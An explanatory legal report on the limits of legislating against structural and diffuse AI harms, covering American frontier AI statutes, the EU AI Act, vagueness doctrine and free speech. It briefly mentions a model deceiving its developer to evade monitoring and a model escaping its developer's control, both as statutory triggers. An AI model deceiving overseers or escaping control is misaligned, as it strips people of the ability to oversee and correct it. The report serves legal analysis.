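# Legal limits on legislating against structural and diffuse AI harms

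## Structural and diffuse harms, and what current statutes count as harm

Structural and diffuse harms are damage that artificial intelligence (AI) can do to a society without an accident, attack or other distinct event. A structural harm comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, and it can happen without any system malfunctioning. A diffuse harm has many causes and affects many people slightly, so it has no single incident, victim or culprit. Much of the debate concerns a few companies or state bodies gaining power that nobody else can check, and people in general losing influence over the economy, culture and government.

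Lawmakers have so far concentrated on harms other than structural and diffuse ones. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a frontier statute, a law that places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union covers such models in its AI Act of 2024. The American statutes deal with sudden disasters whose deaths or losses can be counted. A drafter who wanted to add structural and diffuse harms would face constitutional rules on vague laws and free speech, limits on what a single state may regulate, the question of who could enforce the law, and, in Europe, limits on the EU's own powers. These obstacles may explain why today's statutes leave such harms out, or lawmakers may simply have chosen to omit them.

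### What makes a harm structural or diffuse

"Structural" describes where a harm comes from and "diffuse" describes how it spreads, so a harm can be one without the other.

A structural harm could arise if an insurer keeps people in charge of deciding claims while its competitors hand those decisions to faster, cheaper AI systems. The insurer would lose customers until it did the same. Some years later, hardly anyone in the industry would have a say over which claims get paid, even though every system worked as intended and perhaps no manager wanted that result.

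If a chatbot's tax advice contains a small error that costs thirty million users $40 each, the harm is diffuse. The losses total $1.2 billion, but few people will sue over $40 and many will never notice. The harm is not structural, because its cause is an ordinary malfunction.

Many of the harder cases are both structural and diffuse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, examines AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) that are run by different organisations and interact with one another. Some failures arise from these interactions, which no single organisation's controls cover. On the open internet, where no common authority governs the agents, failures appear at the scale of whole populations, and no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks. This is a problem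 for legislatures, because a statute has to place its duty on somebody.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capability and without AI systems conspiring to take power. Most earlier work on extreme AI risk was about misuse, such as engineered pathogens, or about an AI system abruptly seizing control.

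The argument starts from two reasons large institutions serve people. The first is that people control them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that neglects people badly enough tends to damage itself. The paper uses coffee as an example. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all earn something by supplying it, and the consumer has money to spend mainly because they can do useful work too. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent.

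If AI becomes the cheaper substitute for most human work, that second reason weakens. Workers no longer receive most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are content or represented. The explicit controls also weaken, because a strike by replaceable workers puts little pressure on employers and a boycott by poorer consumers takes little revenue from companies. Companies that gain from automation can spend the gains on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder to use the state to protect human work. Competition keeps the process going, because firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not.

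The mild version of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is the more troublesome one for a lawmaker. People stay well off in absolute terms, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their role in economic decisions shrinks. Output grows and the usual statistics look good. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-driven activity outbids them. A law that applies only after measurable loss would cover the severe version, probably late, and might never cover the mild one.

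The figures for labour and consumption show that people are central to the economy now, but not that this centrality makes institutions behave well. Retired people supply little labour, and democracies still pay them pensions, which suggests that votes alone can do a good deal to protect people. The reply would be that votes have always been backed by a population whose work and taxes the state could not do without. The paper says this implicit mechanism is hard to appreciate because no one has observed its absence. Past states that depended entirely on human labour still enslaved and murdered people, as the paper concedes, so dependence guarantees little beyond a minimum of protection.

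Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do not count handing decisions to AI as disempowerment so long as people keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. They define the extreme outcome as a permanent loss of influence with no realistic way back, even if people survive and prosper. So a drafter has to decide whether to regulate the delegation, which anyone can observe today, or the permanent loss, which nobody could prove until it was too late to legislate.

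### Power concentration

Power concentration means that AI gives a few people, companies or state bodies control that others can no longer check. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish it from gradual disempowerment, in which a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans generally.

It can also happen while every system works as intended. Suppose the head of a tax authority wants to harass political opponents. Today that takes auditors, lawyers and clerks, some of whom will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems have replaced most of these staff, that resistance is gone. Work on making AI reliable and obedient does not help, because the problem gets worse as the systems get better at following instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about harmful human use in general, which may begin with a system working as designed.

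Power concentration may have an identifiable culprit, unlike the loss of influence through competition. That makes it a structural harm but not an especially diffuse one, and possibly easier to legislate against.

### How the statutes define harm

The first attempt at a frontier statute was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage (Fortune, 2024). According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the definition listed several causes of harm, including chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised the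 $500 million as damage from "related incidents", in the plural.

The statutes that became law are tighter and nearly identical to one another. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's version is the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that put it in its current form on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment followed a compromise that replaced much of the original text with California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed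 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and a comparison of the texts supports this.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), and the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend on that term. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the definition.

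| Measure | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Single incident? | How the harm must arise | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no figure in the summaries | At least $500 million | Apparently not; "related incidents" in one summary | Mass-casualty weapons; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; unsupervised acts that would be crimes if a human did them; other grave harms of comparable severity | Inside Global Tech; thezvi |
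| SB 53, California (in force since January 1, 2026) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons; a cyberattack or listed serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user | AGORA |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (effective January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same; a fall in the value of shares does not count | Yes | Same as SB 53 | New York Legislature |
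| SB 315, Illinois (effective January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 | Illinois General Assembly |
| AI Act, Article 3(65), EU | No threshold | No threshold | No | Capabilities specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, with effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" | EU AI Act |

The three American definitions also require that the risk be foreseeable and material, and that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the harm. They exclude information already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. All three statutes apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they reserve their heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

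Almost everything else in these laws depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing this risk, summarise its assessments of it when releasing a model, send regular summaries to the state of the risk from its internal use of models, and avoid misleading statements about it. The duty to report incidents is slightly wider. It covers, for example, a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, but only where the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about displaced workers or concentrated power.

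### Why slow harms fall outside the American wording

The earlier example of the insurer whose industry gradually passes out of human control meets none of the statutory elements. Nobody dies, no property is damaged, no incident occurs, and the models take none of the prohibited routes. Influence over an institution is not property, even though the statutes define property to include intangible kinds.

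The tax chatbot case comes closer to qualifying. Its $1.2 billion in losses is above the threshold, and money people overpaid is plausibly a loss of property. It is debatable whether one software error repeated over thirty million conversations is a "single incident", since none of the statutes defines "incident" on its own. The claim still fails because bad tax advice is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a theft, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. Removing only the words "single incident" would therefore gain a drafter very little, because the list of routes excludes as much as the incident requirement does.

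The definition expressly excludes the obedient tax authority's activity if the authority is federal and acts lawfully. If it belongs to a state, or acts unlawfully, the harm still falls outside the definition because it lacks the required deaths or damage and does not arise by a prohibited route. Other provisions deal with ownership, but only through disclosure. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement which, for a private company, lists everyone with a stake of five percent or more, and Illinois has a similar rule. Officials can then see who owns a developer, but these rules do not limit what the owners may do with their position.

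"Materially contribute" is the only part of the definition that suits slow harms fairly well. It does not require a developer to be the main cause, so several developers could each contribute materially to the same outcome.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". By contrast, the New York and Illinois statutes have officials report any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

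### What "the society as a whole" might include

The EU definition does not require a set number of casualties, a set amount of monetary damage or a specific incident. The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and the risk must be one that can spread at scale across the value chain, which comes close to describing a diffuse harm. The definition also lists "the society as a whole" after public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The phrase would add nothing if it only repeated those items, so there is some reason to read it as covering harms that belong to no particular person. A general loss of human influence would be a natural candidate.

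That reading has two difficulties. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Gradual disempowerment could result from ordinary models that are widely adopted, and a developer could fairly say that such a risk is specific to adoption and has little to do with frontier capabilities. The definition also ties the risk to a significant impact on the Union market, a phrase that reflects the powers under which the EU legislated. Neither point rules the harm out, and the drift of the insurance industry would certainly affect the market.

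Elsewhere, the Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3 as an incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This list is broader than the American one, but it still describes events. A provider might therefore have to assess a slow harm as a systemic risk without ever having an incident to report.

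### How American courts test a statute

Most of the obstacles a drafter meets in the United States are lawsuits by developers, often filed before the law takes effect. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, a general law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. According to the National Law Review, xAI based its complaint on free speech, the dormant commerce clause (the limit on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce), due process and equal protection.

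A facial challenge attacks the law itself, and if it succeeds, the state usually cannot enforce the provision against anyone. The challenger must ordinarily show that the provision would be invalid in every application. In free-speech cases, the challenger need only show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to the legitimate ones. An as-applied challenge contests only how the law applies to a particular challenger on particular facts, and if the state loses, the rest of the law stands. Broad wording invites facial challenges because a clause broad enough to cover almost anything will include a good deal of protected speech.

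Developers will usually also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law during the case. They have to show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. Courts treat even a short loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so a developer that will probably win on a speech claim tends to get the injunction. A case can last for years, and the statute may never take effect.

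How closely a court examines a law depends on what the law regulates. Ordinary economic rules get rational-basis review, under which the challenger has to rule out every legitimate reason the legislature might have had, and the state doesn't have to offer evidence. Laws that burden speech get one of two demanding tests. Strict scrutiny, which laws usually fail, applies to most laws that single out speech for its content. The state must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive means would serve it. Intermediate scrutiny, which laws often survive, applies to many laws that burden speech without regard to its content and to much regulation of advertising. The state must prove an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the rule.

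The challenger must therefore first show that the law burdens speech. The burden then shifts to the state, which must justify the law, even at the injunction stage, with evidence that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. Such evidence is harder to provide for slow harms. The case for gradual disempowerment is a chain of reasoning about the future, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the rest. A legislature may regulate business conduct on the basis of such an argument, but the argument may well be insufficient to justify regulating speech.

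### Five clauses and four verdicts

Obstacles like these are easier to judge against specific wording. The five clauses below were written for that purpose and don't come from any actual bill.

1. *General-duty clause.* No developer may deploy a model that materially contributes to the concentration of power or the disempowerment of humans.
2. *Persuasion clause.* No developer may offer a model optimised to change users' political opinions.
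3. *Report clause.* Each large developer must publish yearly (a) counts of the tasks and decisions that its models took over from people and (b) its assessment of how its models affect the distribution of power.
4. *Human-decision clause.* No employer or public body may let an AI system make the final decision on dismissal, benefits or prosecution.
5. *Control clause.* (a) No one may supply a public body with a model built to serve an undisclosed person. (b) No one may control more than a set share of frontier computing capacity.

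The general-duty clause is what a drafter might try first. It borrows "materially contributes" from the existing statutes and replaces their casualties with the new harms. The persuasion clause covers one way of gaining power over voters. The report clause prohibits nothing, but requires numbers in part (a) and an opinion in part (b). The human-decision clause regulates the people who use developers' products rather than the developers themselves. Part (a) of the control clause covers a hidden loyalty inside a government system, and part (b) covers size alone.

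Each gap that the clauses try to fill can then be given one of four verdicts. A gap is *forced* if no wording would survive in court, and *narrowed* if only a weaker version would. It is *chosen* if settled law permits the clause but drafters left it out, and *unsettled* if no court has decided the point. The verdict applies to the gap, regardless of whether the sample wording would survive. For example, if the general-duty clause would fail as written but a tighter clause could cover part of the harm, the gap would still count as narrowed.

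## Defining the harm precisely enough to survive a vagueness challenge

A developer suing over the general-duty clause would probably first argue that it is too vague to obey. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give fair notice of what it forbids and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. This rule, the vagueness doctrine, binds both Congress and the states. xAI relied on it in its complaint against Colorado's AI Act. EU law has a similar principle, legal certainty.

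### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The usual statement of both tests comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). In 1969 Richard Grayned joined a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the treatment of its Black students. He was fined $25 under a city ordinance against wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. He argued that nobody could tell what the ordinance prohibited. The Court said that a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it forbids. It also said that officials need explicit standards, because otherwise police officers, judges and juries end up making basic policy case by case.

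The Court called the question close but upheld the ordinance. The phrase "tends to disturb" worried the justices, but they expected the Illinois courts to apply it only to actual or imminent disruption. On that reading, the city had to show that the person wilfully made noise that was incompatible with normal school activity and caused the disruption. A year earlier the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against groups who behaved in a way "annoying" to passers-by, a standard that depended on who was passing. The school ordinance was clearer because anyone can compare a disrupted school day with a normal one.

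Courts do not apply the two tests with the same rigour to every law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), a shop challenged an ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it and said that economic rules may be less precise, because businesses can be expected to read the law in advance and can often ask the regulator what it means. Laws with civil penalties may also be less precise than those with criminal ones. A requirement that the person acted knowingly can make up for some imprecision, but a law that threatens free speech must meet a stricter test. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these "blunt categorizations". They can conflict when applied to an AI statute, which may regulate a business with civil penalties while the regulated product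 consists largely of text.

*Hoffman Estates* also made facial challenges difficult. A business had to show that an economic rule was vague in all its applications, and it could not argue that the rule was vague as applied to others if the rule clearly covered its own conduct. The Court loosened the all-applications requirement in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which held that a law can be void for vagueness even if some conduct plainly falls within it.

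### Which open-ended standards have survived

*United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) is the case that looks worst for the general-duty clause. A 1919 federal law made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessaries. Prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer under it for selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this part of the law set no ascertainable standard of guilt.

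Trial judges had already interpreted the words in conflicting ways. A judge in Tennessee said that a dealer who bought one lot of shoes at $8 a pair and an identical lot at $12, and sold both at $18, was clearly profiteering on the first. A judge in Washington state told a jury that the current market value mattered and that what the seller had originally paid barely did. Neither the word "willfully" nor officials' attempts to set their own standard cured the vagueness. The Court agreed with the lower court that the provision amounted to punishing "all acts detrimental to the public interest" whenever a judge and jury thought them unreasonable, a description that comes worryingly close to fitting the general-duty clause.

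The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nash v. United States* (1913) upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which bans restraints of trade without saying how much restraint is too much. The defendants objected that an honest businessman could go to prison because a jury disagreed with his judgement. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied for the Court that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on estimating "some matter of degree" as a jury later would. He also noted that the Act drew on existing common law on restraint of trade. Eight years later, *L. Cohen Grocery* distinguished cases such as *Nash* on the ground that the text or subject of those statutes supplied some standard.

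The U.S. Constitution limits what a law can make people estimate. In *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court accepted that businesses may have to judge what counts as an undue restraint of trade, but it held Kentucky's law unconstitutional because it made them guess what their goods would be worth under market conditions that did not exist.

*Johnson* applied a similar idea to risk. A federal law lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime, rather than look at what the defendant had done, and decide whether it was dangerous enough to qualify. For burglary, the estimated danger depends on whether the judge pictures an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon.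 The Court struck the provision down because both the risk and the threshold were uncertain.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) reached the same result for a similar phrase in a law that made immigrants deportable. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but the Court applied the strict version of the vagueness doctrine because the consequences are so severe. A law is therefore not guaranteed a more lenient test just because it is labeled civil.

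Neither case rules out laws about risk. In *Johnson* the U.S. Supreme Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. A drafter can have courts decide whether a particular deployment created a substantial risk of a defined harm. A law that had them decide what a typical model of that kind does to a typical society would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

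### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

The closest recent test of a broadly worded technology law is the challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which restricts how online businesses may use children's data and design their services. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued its second main ruling in the case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, on March 12, 2026. It kept an injunction against five provisions because they were probably too vague.

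One of the five barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way it knew, or should have known, was "materially detrimental" to that child's health or well-being. Three others allowed certain uses of data only if, among other things, the business had a compelling reason to think they were in the "best interests of children". The fifth prohibited dark patterns (designs that manipulate users' choices) that led children to do something materially detrimental to themselves. The state could seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

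California said the words had ordinary meanings, and gave examples such as using a child's data to recommend tobacco or to connect the child with an abuser. The Ninth Circuit regarded these as extreme cases. The Act gave no guidance on the difficult cases of lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. Because the provision referred to "a child", a service with millions of young users might break the law whenever a regulator thought one of them had suffered enough harm.

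The phrase "best interests" did not survive the vagueness challenge, even though family courts use it routinely. A family judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life, whereas the Act required a business to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. The knowledge requirement did not cure the vagueness, because a business cannot know that something is "materially detrimental" until it knows what that phrase means.

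The ruling matters even to drafters who avoid regulating speech. The trial judge had found that NetChoice would probably lose its free-speech challenges to the data and dark-pattern rules, but those rules still failed on vagueness grounds. The appeals court also conceded that some examples were fairly clear, which under *Hoffman Estates* might once have been enough to defeat a facial challenge.

The ruling is preliminary. The court lifted the injunction against most of the Act and sent the case back to the trial court. Johnson (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Act, stresses in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that NetChoice has largely failed against California's child-safety laws in the Ninth Circuit. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, points out that other states'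 design codes use the same terms and may now face challenges too.

Three months later, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a divided Sixth Circuit panel rejected a vagueness challenge to an Ohio law that requires parental consent before children accept a social media platform's terms. One of the two judges in the majority wrote that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth", according to WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media* (2026). But NetChoice had argued that the law was unclear about which websites it covered, and what a covered website had to do was fairly plain. Frontier AI statutes already identify their targets by computing power and revenue, so a drafter adding structural harms faces California's problem of defining the harm.

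### The general-duty clause, word by word

The clause reads: no developer may *deploy* a model that *materially contributes* to the *concentration of power* or the *disempowerment of humans*.

A definition can limit "deploy" to making a model available to others, but "materially contributes" is harder to make precise. In the existing statutes, the phrase connects a model to a single disaster, after which investigators could trace what the model did, whereas the general-duty clause applies it to a condition of society. A developer would have to compare today's distribution of power with the one that would exist if it had never released the model, allowing for whatever its customers would have bought instead. That comparison is very similar to the guess that *International Harvester* ruled out.

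"Concentration of power" does not specify what kind of power it covers or at what level that power becomes concentrated. Suppose thousands of small law firms use one developer's model to win cases against large firms they could not have fought before. Power has spread among law firms but also gathered at the developer. The phrase gives no way to weigh one against the other, so two juries could reasonably disagree about whether power has become concentrated.

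Specialists do not agree on "disempowerment" either. If an insurer's staff keep the authority to overrule its claims model but hardly ever use it, Kulveit and colleagues would count this as relative disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki would not, as long as the staff's authority remains real and the company could go back to human decisions. Reading both before releasing its model would not help a developer determine its legal position.

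The words "of humans" make the vagueness worse. They could refer to one dismissed clerk, in which case the clause covers almost any automation, or to humanity as a whole, in which case perhaps no single model will ever qualify.

The clause clearly applies in a few cases. A developer that built a model to help a general overthrow an elected government would have trouble claiming that the clause was unclear. But that example gives ordinary developers little guidance, just as California's example of the abuser gave little to ordinary websites. The clause would very probably fail a vagueness challenge as a criminal law, and probably as a civil rule too, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

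### Whether any definition could be good enough

Vagueness doctrine is partly about who makes policy. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, a law review article, explains that in recent decades the Supreme Court has described the danger of handing lawmaking to police, prosecutors and juries as more important than lack of notice. A legislature that bans "disempowerment" without deciding how much influence people should keep over their institutions, and how much efficiency to give up for it, leaves that policy choice to whoever brings the first case. This problem remains even if, as one response holds, the subject is inherently vague and no wording could make the ban precise.

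Defenders of broad wording can point to the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that carries prison sentences and has survived for more than a century without defining "restraint of trade". Accident law uses "reasonable care", the standard SB 1047 would have imposed on AI developers. If courts can apply these phrases, they might learn to apply "concentration of power". *Hoffman Estates* offers some support, because the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from no standard at all.

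The antitrust precedent is weaker than it looks because *Nash* relied partly on the common law behind the Sherman Act, and there is no comparable body of decisions on disempowerment. In addition, *Void for Vagueness* (2022) argues that the Act itself is vague, partly because judges have moved away from bright-line rules.

Reasonable care differs from the general-duty clause in another way. In an ordinary negligence case, nobody doubts that a broken leg is an injury, so the jury only has to decide whether the defendant was careful enough to avoid it. A statute could reasonably require developers to take care against a defined structural harm and let juries judge how careful they were, but the phrase "reasonable care" would not define the harm.

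Some structural harms are easier to define than others. Courts have long experience deciding whether a company dominates a market, and a statute could use their terms even if it leaves antitrust remedies alone. Courts have much less experience measuring how far citizens influence the state.

### Repairing the clause in four stages

A redraft can start with something countable. The insurance industry that gradually passes out of human control suggests a candidate:

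> No developer may supply models that together make more than 30 percent of the final decisions on home insurance claims in this state in any calendar year. A model's decision is final if it takes effect without prior review by a person with authority to change it.

The 30 percent figure is arbitrary, but vagueness doctrine requires a limit that people can know, and choosing a good one is up to the legislature. The definition no longer uses the words "contributes", "power" and "disempowerment". It relies instead on something that can be measured, like the school day in *Grayned*.

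This precision severely limits what the clause covers. Suppose the state has 200,000 home insurance claims a year, so that the limit is 60,000. A developer whose models decide 70,000 claims breaks the law. But if four developers' models decide 50,000 each, all four developers comply, even though models decide every claim in the market. An insurer can also keep decisions out of the count by paying someone to look at each one for two seconds. The clause doesn't cover any other industry, or elections, the news or the army.

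The second stage adds *knowingly* before "supply". Without it, a developer could break the law because its customers used a general-purpose model for claims and never mentioned it. The addition should also help in court, since what the developer must know is now a number. But a developer can avoid knowing by never asking its customers what they do. "Knows or has reason to know" would catch some of these developers, but it would lead to disputes over which warning signs should have been enough. Under either version, developers would not be liable for the early years of a slow change that nobody has yet noticed.

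The third stage adds a safe harbour, a set of steps that guarantees compliance:

> A developer complies with this section if it counts these decisions every quarter and accepts no new home insurance customers from 90 days after the count passes the limit.

The safe harbour gives a developer a definite course to follow when it is unsure whether a decision counts. But it also preserves existing concentration. The developer with 70,000 decisions, or 35 percent of the market, may keep all its insurer customers and could reach 50 percent if they grow. A safe harbour can't make a vague prohibition clear by itself, because a developer outside it would still not know what the law forbids.

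California's experience suggests keeping the safe harbour separate from riskier provisions. The state's Design Code originally gave businesses 90 days to correct a violation after a warning. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked this safe harbour because it was grammatically inseparable from a reporting duty that probably violated free speech rights. Two years later the court still could not determine whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the Code without the safe harbour. A drafter can reduce this risk by giving the safe harbour its own section and stating whether the other sections should stay in force if a court blocks it.

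The fourth stage tries to win back some of the lost coverage by letting an agency write the details:

> The agency shall by rule set limits for other classes of decision about housing, credit, employment or medical care. It shall set each limit low enough that users could replace the developer's models with another supplier's, or with human staff, within one year.

A statute that has an agency set the limits by rule can cover many industries without making developers interpret "disempowerment", because they have to obey only the published limits. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that administrative regulation is often enough to clarify an uncertain standard in economic regulation. Officials who tried to define a fair price for sugar failed to save a criminal prohibition, but that prohibition already bound everyone, whereas the new limits here would bind nobody until the agency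 had published a rule.

The weakness of this stage is that an industry could automate most of its decisions while the agency consults, publishes drafts and defends its first rule in court. The test of replacement within a year is also better suited to dependence on one developer than to dependence on the four developers who share a whole market. An agency could set a combined limit for all four only if the statute authorised it, and the drafter would then have to specify how much human decision-making the law is meant to preserve.

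### How much Congress can leave to an agency

If Congress writes the law, the fourth stage must satisfy two further doctrines. The first, the nondelegation doctrine, bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. In practice, Congress can delegate broadly if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute under this test since 1935.

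*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed that Congress can adequately limit an agency's discretion to raise money without setting a numerical cap. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for groups such as rural households and schools. The challengers objected that the statute set no maximum amount. The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three because it told the agency to raise what was "sufficient", which ruled out raising more than the programme needed, and described the kinds of service that could qualify.

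The fourth-stage clause looks fairly safe on that reasoning because it lists the classes of decision and gives a test for each limit. An instruction to "prevent the disempowerment of humans" would be much more open to challenge, because it states an aim with hardly any limits. The three dissenting justices in *Consumers' Research* would have enforced a stricter rule, so a prudent drafter would include more detail than the majority required.

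Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress in the statute when an agency claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an older provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to limit the automation of decisions under an old consumer-protection law could expect similar treatment.

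Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress will have to pass new legislation before agencies can license AI models, because of the major questions doctrine and other parts of administrative law. They also warn that agency procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI development. Their subject is dangerous models rather than structural harm, and Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the work as a starting point, but the conclusion applies readily to structural harm too. A new statute can satisfy the doctrine by explicitly granting the disputed power, such as the power to limit one developer's share of credit decisions. General language about protecting human influence would invite a new lawsuit each time the agency used it for something important.

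Neither doctrine applies to state legislatures in its federal form, because both concern the powers of Congress and federal agencies. But state constitutions have their own limits on delegation, and some state courts enforce them more strictly than the Supreme Court enforces the federal limit. A clause that is valid in one state may therefore need to give the agency more detailed instructions in another.

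## Restricting what a model says and how it persuades

The persuasion clause bars developers from offering a model optimised to change users' political opinions. Even if a drafter defined every term in the clause, a developer would object that it violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which bars Congress and the states from abridging freedom of speech. The banned models work by producing text about politics, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than any other kind.

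The state could avoid the objection if a model's text did not count as speech. The clause would then be an ordinary product regulation and would need only a rational basis.

### Whether a model's output is speech

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, bases the argument for protection on the rights of the people who make and use models, so the models need no rights of their own. Users have a right to receive information and to create speech with whatever tools they like. Developers decide what to train a model on, what it should refuse and how it should handle a contested question, much as editors decide what to print. The lawyer Jess Miers likewise argues in Brookings' *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2024 discussion, that each layer of a system may contain editorial choices traceable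 to a person. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) helps developers because the U.S. Supreme Court treated the way social media platforms select and rank other people's posts as expressive activity.

The right to receive information is probably harder for a state to overcome than the right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign publishers. If that reasoning applies to chatbots, the First Amendment may protect what they write for people who want to read it, regardless of who counts as the speaker.

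Civil-liberties groups also worry about censorship if chatbot output has no protection. EFF (2025), a digital-rights organisation, warns that officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from a free-speech group, adds that private litigants could use the courts to make developers remove ideas they dislike. The first danger is real but somewhat overstated, because in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) the Supreme Court struck down a law that singled out certain "fighting words" for their viewpoint, even though fighting words get almost no protection. A ban on chatbots that criticise the government might therefore fail even if chatbot output were not ordinary protected speech.

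By contrast, Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no person communicates through a model's output. The developer does not know what its model will tell a particular user and might disagree with it, and the user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. Corporations have speech rights, but unlike models, they are associations of people who mean something by what the company publishes.

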